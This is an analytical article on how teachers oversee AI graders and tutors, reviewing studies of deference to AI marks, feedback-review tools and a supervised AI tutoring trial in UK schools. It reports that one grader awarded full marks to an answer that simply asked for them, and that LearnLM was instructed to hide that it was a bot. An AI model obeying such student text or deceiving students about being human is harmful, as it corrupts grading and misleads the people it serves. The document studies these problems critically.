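Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh 5 still ended up 1.38 points from the right mark, or 46% of the original error, even though the information in front of them all but stated that mark. Among teachers who thought AI had proposed the harsh 5, 53% of the error remained. For the lenient marks, 64% remained under the colleague label and 60% under the AI label. If most teachers stayed somewhere between the 5 and the fair mark, then under the AI label, work worth 8 received about 6.4 after review and work worth 2 received about 3.8. In that case, a six-point difference in quality shrank to about 2.6 points in the marks, compared with about 2.7 under the colleague label.

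This looks like anchoring, and it is much larger than any effect the AI label added. But the experiment can't establish anchoring, because no group marked the same work without a suggested grade. Some teachers might have given the weak script a 4 anyway, out of kindness or to reward effort. The only marks teachers gave without a suggestion were for a different exercise, which the researchers used to gauge each teacher's leniency.

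The AI label mattered more than the suggestion itself only if teachers with no suggestion would have strayed from the 8 by more than 1.08 points on average. If that unaided error is *u*, the colleague's 5 added 1.38 − *u* to the gap, and the AI label added at most another 0.30. An error above 1.08 seems large for an exercise with five answers and a complete checklist, but a seven-minute survey with nothing at stake for the student may have produced some careless marking. Carelessness would widen the gap under both labels, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

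The distinction affects what a school needs to fix. Without the AI label's effect, a teacher would still be roughly a point and a half from the right mark, about where a colleague's wrong mark would leave her.

### Which teachers deferred, and why

The AI label's effect on harsh marks was 0.53 among humanities teachers, 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly, 0.46 among those under 51 and 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate. In the opposite groups, the effect was small and not significantly different from zero. In the Monash University press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou drew the strong conclusion that the teachers one might expect to be the most capable and critical users of AI were the most likely to defer to it.

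The paper is rightly more cautious. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both, and the intervals overlap for some of the comparisons, including the one by age. "Younger" here means under 51, in a sample that was on average about nine years older than Greek schoolteachers generally. The results don't show that confident users check worse, though they are a reason not to assume that such users check better.

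The explanation for the effect is less well supported. After entering a mark, teachers rated whoever had proposed the 5 on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility, on a scale from −5 to 5. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares overlap because teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the rest. They interpret the results to mean that a harsh grader seems competent. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

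Yet the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even in the harsh version, where the difference was smaller. The proposed explanation requires that the AI label raise the grader's perceived ability and that higher perceived ability make teachers leave the 5 unchanged. The ratings contradict the first requirement, unless adjusting for teachers' backgrounds reverses the difference. If the label lowered perceived ability, the calculation could still produce a positive figure, but only if teachers deferred more to graders they thought less able, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation.

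The marking may also have shaped the ratings that followed, because a teacher who has just let a 5 stand has a reason to speak well of whoever proposed it. The paper calls this part of its evidence suggestive. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that she was most surprised by the contrast between what teachers said about AI and what they did. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," she said. That is a fair description of the data, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that teachers deferred because the AI seemed capable.

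It also fits poorly with the title of the press release, which EducationHQ adapted for a story about teachers. The experiment measured marks, but the researchers also asked teachers for their opinions. Teachers averaged 0.03, almost exactly neutral, on whether AI can grade fairly, and −1.03 on their willingness to let it grade. Goulas wrote in the Greek newspaper To Vima that teachers are often too tolerant of mistakes from a system they consider objective, which is hard to reconcile with their neutral average on fairness. The Educator's headline, *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, is better, although it is true only of harsh grades.

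### How current AI graders err

How much damage teachers do by deferring to harsh marks depends on how often AI graders are harsh. Two papers from November 2026 give very different impressions of how often that is.

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten answers, in a mixture of Arabic and English, to a real computer graphics midterm at a Saudi university. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, marked 60 papers in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, independently marked 20 of them. The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 of a mark out of 20. The AI was 0.68 of a mark more generous on average, so it nearly always erred in the students' favour. It did worst on questions about drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the answer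 didn't show understanding. Because the study compared the AI with only one human marker on 20 papers, it shows that the AI marked much as AlGhamdi did, but not whether another lecturer would have given similar marks.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on 56 projects by statistics students, scored on a 100-point rubric.

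| AI grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants' marks | Correlation with those marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

A student who got 80 from a teaching assistant could expect about 39 from Opus 5.5. The assistants may have been generous, and the models used a slightly different rubric and had no record of whether the students' code ran. Even so, any teacher would notice if the marks they were passing on were 40 points lower. The table also shows that a school could choose a poor grader if it looked at only one measure. Haiku came closest to the assistants' average but was the worst at ranking the projects in the same order as they did, whereas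 Opus was the best at ranking them but would have failed many of the students.

A harsh model was not necessarily checking the work closely. Alexander took one AI-written project, made seven copies and planted a different error in each. Opus 5.5 gave 82% to both the original and a copy whose main finding was wrong. Across all seven graders, the wrong finding lowered the average mark by three percentage points. Only invented data lowered it sharply, and Haiku gave even that copy 100%. If teachers do judge a model's competence by its strictness, they are using a poor measure.

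Other comparisons suggest that whether AI marks too high or too low depends on the model and the task. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than humans did. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models, which a school could run on its own computers, mark 1,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 10. Twelve gave lower marks than the human raters on average, and the other six did not.

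But all 18 models pushed marks towards the middle. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to those that people had scored 1. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when three leading commercial models marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. All three models overmarked the weakest work and undermarked the strongest. Combining their marks didn't help, because they shared the error.

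This makes the Greek experiment more relevant to practice than its artificial task suggests. Giving a 5 to work that deserves an 8 or a 2 exaggerates the mistake that current graders make most consistently. Strong students get marks that are too low, and the AI label made teachers less willing to correct this error. Weak students get marks that are too high, and the Greek teachers also left more than half of that error in place, regardless of who had supposedly made it.

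### When it is reasonable to defer

A teacher might say she defers because the AI marks better than she does, which is a serious objection to treating every unchanged mark as a failure. Corsi and colleagues cite research on UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between two people marking the same compulsory work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the unit. AlGhamdi's 0.97 is above that range. If the AI agrees with an expert more closely than another expert would, a teacher who overrules it on a hunch will often make the mark worse.

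The argument can be made exact in a simple case. Suppose that the teacher's marks and the AI's are both right on average, and that their errors are independent, with typical sizes *t* for the teacher and *m* for the machine (strictly, standard deviations). The most accurate combined mark gives the AI's mark a weight of

*t*² / (*t*² + *m*²)

and gives the rest of the weight to the teacher's. If the teacher typically errs by 1 point and the AI by half a point, the AI gets a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8. If she would give an essay 8 and the AI gives it 5, the best estimate is 5.6. Two equally good markers should split the difference at 6.5, and 6.5 is roughly where the Greek teachers ended up on the harsh version. Perhaps, then, they were treating the 5 as a second opinion and giving it the respect they would give anyone's.

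The checklist counts against this explanation. A second opinion is valuable when a marker is uncertain, and a list showing four right answers out of five leaves little doubt, unless the teacher suspected that the wrong answer was worth more than the others. Confidence in the AI's accuracy also wouldn't explain why the label mattered for harsh marks but had no detectable effect on lenient ones. Besides, the teachers rated the AI as the less able marker.

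The objection is stronger for real grading, but under the formula it requires the AI to be right on average. A grader that pulls every mark towards the middle will, on average, mark a very good essay too low, so its low mark is weak evidence against the teacher's high one. The teacher would also need to know *m* for her own students, which she can't learn from a published figure. Corsi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best result was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was the best at all three.

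A local check is possible. Rangel and Davalos used human-scored essays to work out how to convert three models' marks, combined with essay length, to the human scale. On the same kind of measure as Corsi's, 25 such essays brought agreement to 0.72 and 100 brought it to 0.76, which is about how well two human raters agree. Without this correction, the best of the 18 models reached only 0.60. (Two proprietary models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, reached 0.75 and 0.73 without correction, though on just 50 essays.) But a teacher with a class of 26 would have to score nearly every student's essay by hand to get 25, so the method suits a department better than a single teacher. It also reproduces the human raters' preference for long essays, which would give students who found out a reason to pad theirs.

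Even an accurate AI may not improve a person's decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Information about the patient that the AI lacked did help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct such mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a human or an AI alone, rather than to a human assisted by AI.

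Blind trust in machines alone doesn't explain this result well. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also found that people underreacted to AI predictions in a fact-checking task, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. A person can therefore undervalue an AI's advice and still check it badly.

The radiology result suggests dividing the marking between AI and teacher. An AI that has proved reliable on short factual answers could mark those alone, and the teacher could mark drawings, unusual essays and scripts near a pass mark without seeing an AI mark first. She would then spend her time where she has information that the software lacks. In their comments, several Greek teachers mentioned such information, including illness, learning difficulties and lessons missed because a teacher was away. The school should decide whether those things change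 a mark, but an AI grader given only the script can't take them into account. However, nobody would routinely check the marks given by AI alone, so only spot checks or complaints would reveal errors in them.

### Three follow-up trials without results

Every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong. A teacher who rejected all suggestions on principle would have looked like a perfect overseer, and the experiment could not measure how often teachers change correct AI marks to wrong ones, the *f* in the accuracy formula. The team has registered three more trials that would fill this and other gaps. Their planned end dates have all passed, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. In August, Monash Business School still described the work on bias and training as future projects.

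Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers and include the missing control group. For each of several short pieces of work, a teacher would see no suggestion, an AI's mark, or an AI's mark with some context and a one-sentence reason. Only some of the suggestions would be right. That design could measure how many errors teachers correct and how many correct marks they make wrong, and separate the effect of the suggestion from ordinary differences between markers.

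AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) sets out a trial in which 3,000 teachers would mark real handwritten work under randomly assigned student names. A third would work alone, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and the rest would have an assistant set up to be either fair or harsh. The trial would test whether AI help narrows or widens any difference in marks between names. It comes closer to classroom use, since teachers would consult an assistant and no checklist is mentioned.

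The trial that matters most for school policy tests teacher training. AEA RCT Registry's *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026) describes a free eight-week course for 1,200 teachers, half of whom would start later and serve as a comparison group. Those who start at once would spend five weeks learning to use AI. A random half of them would then spend three weeks learning to check it for errors and bias and to decide when to overrule a recommendation, while the other half learned about unrelated digital tools. All would mark work with AI suggestions of varying strictness. There is some reason to expect the lessons on checking to help, because similar teaching made the students in Skitka's flying task follow fewer wrong instructions, although they still followed many.

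## Reviewing AI-written feedback before students receive it

The Greek teachers reviewed numerical scores, but AI graders also write comments. These comments can praise a mistake, or be accurate but too long for a 15-year-old to read. Two systems, one used mainly in Brazil and the other in Michigan, have a person review the comments before students receive them, and both log what the reviewer does.

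### Tutoria

Tutoria is a feedback platform for short written answers that works with the course software Moodle and Google Classroom. The teacher first tags an answer, or parts of it, as correct, partly correct or incorrect. An LLM then drafts a comment from the question, the answer and the tag. The teacher can send the draft unchanged, edit it or rewrite it. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 drafts and what 117 teachers did with them. The answers came from settings such as high school chemistry and introductory computer science, some in ordinary classes and some in earlier experiments.

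The teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts, or 77.8%, unchanged. Almost half of the teachers never edited one, while the top tenth changed about two-thirds of theirs. This spread may partly reflect small numbers of drafts per teacher, rather than differences in how careful the teachers were. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few must have reviewed a great many and most probably saw only a handful. A teacher who received three good drafts and sent all three unchanged would count as never editing.

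When teachers did edit, they mostly cut. Their edits shortened drafts from an average of 48 words to 41, about the length of the drafts they left alone, and usually preserved the meaning. Teachers were also more likely to edit long explanations than simple statements of what was right or wrong. A few edits changed the meaning. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct statement with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete. Another kept the verdict that the answer was correct but replaced the praise with a warning about plagiarism, which the model's draft had not mentioned.

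Teachers may still have read the drafts they didn't edit. Borchers and colleagues warn that accepting a draft does not necessarily mean agreeing with it or trusting it, since teachers may be short of time or want to avoid the effort of editing. Acceptance also doesn't prove negligence, because nobody measured how many drafts were faulty. If 5% (67 drafts) were faulty, the teachers' 299 edits could have fixed them all, but if 30% were, at least 106 faulty drafts reached students.

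The tags are a reason to expect fewer serious errors than in an ordinary AI grader, because the teacher has already decided whether the answer is right. The model should call a wrong answer right only if she tagged it wrongly or the model didn't follow her tag. Teachers using other tools have been less satisfied. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 US teachers who had tried an AI grading platform with their classes. After weighting, 18% called its feedback incorrect or misleading and 24% called it vague or unhelpful. These percentages are shares of teachers, so they don't measure how much of the feedback was faulty.

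Borchers and colleagues also trained models to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, the best model would rate the edited one as more likely to be edited about 75% of the time, though the margin of error extended down to 54%. They suggest that better predictions could direct teachers to the drafts most likely to need work. But a model trained on past edits learns what teachers noticed, so it would probably flag long comments, and it would not flag errors that teachers habitually miss.

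### FeedbackWriter

FeedbackWriter, which Lu, Ju and colleagues describe in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), breaks the review into smaller steps. A teaching assistant sees the student's essay on screen beside a rubric of about 35 items. One item might require the student to explain that consumers and producers both bear the burden of a tax.

For each item, GPT-4o finds the relevant sentences in the essay, and the program highlights them. The model then judges whether the student has met the item, and a coloured checkbox shows the result. If the student wrote only about consumers, the model marks the item as missing and drafts a question that hints at the gap, such as who bears the burden of the tax. A comment that instructors have used in earlier semesters appears next to this draft. The assistant can move the highlight, flip the judgment or ask for a new draft.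 The box for the comment that the student will read stays empty until the assistant inserts one of the two suggestions or types something.

Lu and colleagues tested FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025, with 354 students, 11 teaching assistants and 1,366 essays. Students wrote a first draft and a revision for each of two assignments. For the first assignment, teaching assistants in randomly chosen sections used FeedbackWriter, while the rest used the same screen without AI suggestions. The two groups swapped for the second assignment.

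Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote better revisions. Their average score rose from 47% to 69% between drafts, while the other students' average rose from 50% to 67%. The adjusted difference was 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items, an effect of half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50). The groups did not differ significantly on a test the day after the revisions were due. The assistants spent about as long grading with the AI as without it.

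GPT-4o scored the essays using the same rubric procedure that had produced the suggestions, so a student who followed the suggestions exactly would tend to score well, whether or not an economist would have thought the essay better. However, Lu and colleagues had an expert judge 60 of the essays, and GPT-4o matched the expert on 84.6% of 2,100 rubric judgments.

It matters more for oversight that no group of students received the AI's comments unreviewed, so the trial does not show what the assistants' review contributed. It does show that assistants with the AI gave more useful feedback than assistants without it. They also gave more comments, averaging about 15 per essay on first drafts for the second assignment, compared with 7.5 without the AI.

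### What the assistants accepted

The logs cover 703 essays that assistants reviewed with AI suggestions. The assistants reversed 11.3% of the model's rubric judgments and kept the rest. Of the 6,121 comments they sent, 3,141 started as AI suggestions and 1,348 as instructors' earlier comments. The assistants edited 806 (18%) of these adopted comments. Some edits pointed the student to a particular passage, and others cut explanation. When a student had missed a whole concept, an assistant might replace several comments with one.

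The AI program drafted a comment for every rubric item, nearly 25,000 in all, and the assistants used about one in eight. Many of the unused comments would have been praise for items that the student had met.

These figures show the effect of the empty comment box. In Tutoria, a tired teacher can send a draft she hasn't read. In FeedbackWriter, if a tired assistant does nothing, the student gets no comment rather than an unchecked one. But the checkboxes are already filled in, so any judgment the assistant overlooks stands, and the assistants used those judgments to set scores.

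The assistants probably left some wrong judgments uncorrected. If the model erred in the tool as often as it disagreed with the expert, about 15.4% of its judgments were wrong. The assistants flipped 11.3%, so even if every flip was correct, they missed about a quarter of the errors. This is a rough estimate because it relies on one expert and a small sample of essays.

In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgment before looking at the AI's. The logs don't show whether they did, and the interface did not require it. The assistants also said they could easily spot a judgment that was too strict but might overlook one that was too lenient. This fits the Greek experiment, where teachers left more of the lenient error uncorrected.

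Flips fell from more than four per essay on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics. For example, an item about policies "discussed in class" became an instruction to name at least two from a list. That is plausible, but the essay was also different, and the groups had swapped, so different assistants were using the AI.

These assistants had all earned an A or A+ in the course and taken a semester of training in giving feedback. They also met weekly to agree on standards. Few schoolteachers have that much support for checking a single assignment.

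### Five hours a week

A teacher with five classes of 30 has 150 students. If each student hands in one piece of work a week and she spends two minutes checking the AI's feedback on it, she will spend five hours a week checking. Two minutes is ample for Tutoria comments, which averaged 43 words, but it would allow less than four seconds per rubric item for a Michigan essay.

Whether those five hours save time depends on how often she gave written feedback before. If she wrote comments every week, at four minutes each, review cuts her work from ten hours a week to five. But if she gave written feedback only once every four weeks, because that was all she could manage, her work rises from ten hours every four weeks to twenty. AI makes it easier to give feedback often, but each extra comment takes time to check. The Michigan assistants saved no time, although their students received more feedback.

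A teacher who can't find five hours will check less carefully or check fewer pieces. Designers have proposed several ways to reduce the harm but have tested few of them with teachers.

### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

The Michigan assistants said they chose to make their own judgment before looking at the AI's, but software could enforce this order by hiding the AI's judgment until the reviewer has recorded one. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested such a procedure with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points to create errors. They told the participants that the AI could be wrong, but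 not that any scores had been altered.

The raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Scoring first and receiving a warning therefore did not make them good at spotting errors, but these steps may still have protected the final scores. The raters changed their own score in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, so an error they missed usually had no effect on the final score.

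The raters revised even less often when the AI was right, only 17% of the time, so they missed chances to correct their scores. In a video on cell division, the AI correctly flagged that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, a mistake that all 12 raters had let pass. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 of a point after they saw the AI's view. But no group rescored the videos without AI, so a second look alone might have helped just as much.

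The test used videos instead of student work. It also had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start, so it can't show how much scoring first helped. Tutoria's tags are a quicker version of marking first, in which the teacher records only whether an answer is right before the model writes feedback. Teachers have used the tags in real classes, but Borchers and colleagues did not compare them with a version that had no tags.

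### Sending only uncertain cases to the teacher

Another approach is to have the software estimate its confidence in each mark and send the teacher only the doubtful ones. This works if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the marks given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct (*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, 2026).

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CHiLLER* on a data mining exam that a teacher at Stockholm University had already marked. The AI was off by two or more marks on 12 of the 180 answers held back for the test. The table shows how many of these large errors the teacher would have seen at different confidence thresholds. The last column applies the same proportions to 150 pieces of work at two minutes each.

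| Confidence below which an answer goes to the teacher | Answers sent | Large errors among them | Weekly checking time for 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 of 12 | 32 minutes |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 of 12 | 48 minutes |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 of 12 | 88 minutes |
| No threshold, teacher checks all | 180 | 12 of 12 | 300 minutes |

At the middle setting, the teacher would do about a sixth of the checking and see nine of the 12 large errors. The other three would reach students unchecked, as would 24 marks that were off by one.

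The AI also saves less marking than it seems to. To adapt the grader to this exam and calibrate its confidence, Raikote and colleagues used 796 answers that the teacher had marked by hand. Together with the 29 doubtful ones, that is 825 of the exam's 976 answers. Calibrating the grader on earlier years of the course instead left it overconfident. In another test, a grader without enough adaptation gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that just asked for full marks. An earlier study by the same group, *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI could mark only 35–65% of the responses in three short-answer datasets by itself at an expert standard.

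These were replays of old marking, with no teacher reviewing anything. They assume that the teacher corrects every error she is sent.

### Confidence tags and explanations

A milder version shows the teacher everything but labels each mark as high or low confidence. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) tested this on 14 primary mathematics teachers at a Singapore education company. The teachers could mark each answer themselves or look at the AI's mark and then accept or change it. A quarter of the AI's marks were wrong. Some marks came with a step-by-step explanation and others with a short summary.

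| Explanation | Confidence tag | Wrong AI marks overturned | Right AI marks overturned | Ratio, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 57% | 5% | 12.1 |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 14% | 4.6 |
| Summary | High | 64% | 13% | 5.0 |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 36% | 1.9 |

The confidence tags affected how often teachers accepted the AI's marks. With step-by-step explanations, they accepted the mark for 84% of the high-confidence answers and 48% of the low-confidence ones. This saves effort when the tag is right. But of the conditions in the table, teachers overturned the AI's errors least often when detailed explanations appeared with a high-confidence tag.

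The ratio in the last column is close to *c*/*f* in the accuracy formula, if teachers who overturned a wrong mark replaced it with the right one. Checking improves accuracy only when that ratio exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). In a separate test, the same AI gave exactly the right mark on 84% of four-mark questions, so the threshold is 5.25, which only the first row of the table exceeds. On one-mark questions the AI was right 98.4% of the time, so the threshold is about 62, and these teachers would have lowered accuracy whichever display they used. The individual percentages are uncertain because there were only 14 teachers and few wrong marks, but the gap between the first row's ratio of 12 and the threshold of 62 is wide. This supports leaving the simplest questions to the AI, apart from spot checks.

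Explanations alone may make reviewers more likely to err when the AI is wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors to judge whether other tutors had praised students effectively, with help from an AI that was wrong on a fifth of the items. On those items, the tutors erred 52% of the time without AI help, 66% when they saw its verdict and 75% when they also saw its written reasoning. Reading the reasoning raised the average time per item from about 6 seconds to 10, without significantly improving overall accuracy.

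The same tutors also rejected much good advice. When they saw only the AI's verdict, they were right on 70% of all items, but they would have been right on 80% if they had accepted every verdict. A remedy that only made them more suspicious could have lowered their accuracy further.

### Planted errors

Dong and colleagues used planted errors to test their raters, and a school could do the same with its teachers. The software would occasionally insert a deliberately wrong comment. If a teacher approved it, the software would tell her it was planted and withhold it from the student. This method suits prior review because the student hasn't seen the feedback yet. It would also give an estimate of how many bad drafts get past the person checking them, which the Tutoria logs don't provide.

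The estimate would be imprecise for any one teacher. If she caught 9 of 20 planted errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. Planting ten errors a week among 150 comments would add 20 minutes to her checking, so a department would do better to pool its teachers' results. Someone would also have to write errors that resemble the AI's real ones, since a teacher who catches an absurd comment may still miss a subtle one.

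Uma and colleagues suggest using planted errors to train teachers too, and compare this to pilots practising for autopilot failures. None of these studies tested whether such practice makes teachers more alert to real errors or only better at finding planted ones.

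## Approving every message of an AI tutor: a trial in five UK schools

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi, a British company with an online mathematics platform, ran a trial in which qualified teachers read every message an AI tutor drafted. No message reached a student until a teacher approved it. Teachers can check written feedback hours later, but here they had to review messages while students waited for a reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes the trial, which is the strongest case so far for supervising an AI tutor this closely.

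### From wrong answer to approved message

Each multiple-choice question on Eedi has one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. Students work through short units, each on one topic. The 165 students in the trial were aged 13 to 15, attended five UK secondary schools and already used the platform for an hour a week in mathematics lessons.

The researchers randomised at two levels. They first assigned each student to hints or tutoring for all seven weeks. When one of the 91 students assigned to hints got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform displayed a pre-written hint about the likely misconception. When one of the 74 students assigned to tutoring got it wrong, the platform opened a chat and randomly chose who would write the tutor's messages. Either a human tutor wrote them alone, or LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for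 teaching, drafted them for a human tutor to review. The same student could therefore have a human tutor in one chat and LearnLM in the next, which makes the comparison between them fairer. The student's screen looked the same in both cases. The 17 tutors both wrote their own messages and reviewed LearnLM's drafts, often on the same day.

One of the drafts came from a chat about common factors. These chats begin when a student's wrong answer alerts the tutors on call and one of them opens a session. The platform sends LearnLM the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the misconception, and instructs it to reply briefly without giving away the answer. Here, LearnLM drafted a message asking whether the student was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and how they got that answer. The tutor could approve, edit or replace the draft, and was supposed to revise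 it until they would be happy to send it as their own. This tutor changed the 2 to a 3 and sent the message.

Like FeedbackWriter's empty comment box, this arrangement means that a tutor who does nothing sends nothing.

### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) exactly as LearnLM wrote them. This is close to the share of Tutoria drafts that teachers sent unedited. They edited or replaced the other 926 LearnLM drafts, and the median edit changed 59 characters.

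The researchers sorted the edits by their apparent purpose. The largest group, 44.3%, adjusted the pace of the conversation, usually to let a student who had found the answer move on. LearnLM had instructions to teach by asking questions, and it often kept asking after the student had had enough. One tutor described the typical student response: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. Tutors removed emojis they thought looked fake and added personal touches. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

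These edits show that the tutors checked more than mathematical accuracy. They changed the pace of roughly one draft in nine, and they could hardly have known to do so without following the conversation. The frequent need for such changes may also have kept them attentive, even though LearnLM seldom got the mathematics wrong.

The researchers' headline figure is slightly higher, at 76.4%, because they counted edits of one or two characters as approvals. Nearly all of those edits removed or changed an emoji, but changing the 2 to a 3 was also a one-character edit, so they counted the correction of a mathematical error as an approval.

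### Five known errors

After the trial, a review of the drafts found no harmful content and five factual errors. Besides the wrong factor, LearnLM referred to three numbers when there were two, put a Chinese word into an English sentence, and twice misreported the student's answer. The researchers put the error rate at 0.1% of the 3,617 drafts.

That rate is a minimum. The paper describes an audit of every draft, but its methods and appendices describe a search for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced. Any error that a tutor approved without noticing would be among the other 2,691, which nobody seems to have checked again. The five known errors, all of which tutors had corrected, make up 0.5% of the 926 drafts, but that isn't the true rate for all drafts either, because tutors were presumably more likely to edit drafts that contained errors.

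The number of errors LearnLM made depends on the share that the tutors caught. If they caught 44%, like the raters in the EduPanel test with planted errors, LearnLM made about 11 errors and six reached students. Even if they caught only 10%, it made about 50, in 1.4% of its drafts. So LearnLM was probably accurate at this task, but the trial provides almost no evidence of how well the tutors spotted errors. Each tutor reviewed an average of 213 drafts, and at most five of the 17 tutors saw one of the known errors. The researchers could have learned more by having someone reread a sample of the approved messages. If a sample of 300 had contained no errors, for example, the error rate among all approved messages would probably be below 1%.

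The audit also relied on humans reviewing AI output. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed a purpose for each edit. Researchers then refined the categories, and two expert tutors checked how the model had applied them. The model's labels may have swayed the reviewers, so the percentages for pace, clarity and tone are less certain than the count of edits.

The finding of no harmful content is more convincing for single messages, because a teacher is unlikely to approve something openly dangerous. It is weaker evidence about rare events. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Craig Barton, the company's head of education, writes that there were no safeguarding issues in "over 3,000 conversations", but 3,617 is the number of drafted messages, and the main analysis includes 467 supervised chats. If one chat in 500 had a serious problem, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing none in 467.

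Approving messages also gave the tutors no control over LearnLM's instructions. LearnLM was told not to let students know that it was a bot, and its instructions included a sample reply reminding a rude student that they were speaking to a real person. The students had consented after hearing that their tutors might use AI support, and a real person did approve each message. A school might still object to these instructions, but a tutor could only have changed individual replies.

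### What supervision added

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints at helping students correct a mistake. The last row is the trial's best measure of learning, because students had to answer a question on a new topic without help. Supervised LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on this measure, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero (−1.4 to +12.4). The researchers calculate a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. The uncertainty may be larger than reported, because the comparison uses 704 tutoring sessions from at most 74 students, and the analysis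 adjusts for each student's earlier performance but doesn't appear to allow for other similarities between the same student's sessions.

Eedi nevertheless announced in a press release that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support. A few months later, Eedi's *Launched* more carefully called the findings "signposts, not conclusions". By contrast, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports a study in which teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

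As in the FeedbackWriter trial, no students received the AI's messages unreviewed, so the results can't show what the review contributed. This leaves the approval rate open to opposite interpretations. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* conclude that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", while *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) concludes that even fine-tuned models may need human oversight to judge consistently what a student needs. The second interpretation has more support, since experienced teachers found something to change in a quarter of the drafts. But the results prove neither, because a teacher may change a message without improving it.

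Some of the tutors' edits may have done harm. According to Barton, Bibi Groot, who co-led the trial for Eedi, thinks LearnLM may have done better on new topics because it made students explain their reasoning, while human tutors tended to diagnose the mistake and fix it quickly. Yet the tutors' most common edit cut that questioning short. If Groot is right, some of those edits may have removed the part of the conversation that helped most, though they may equally have stopped bored students from giving up.

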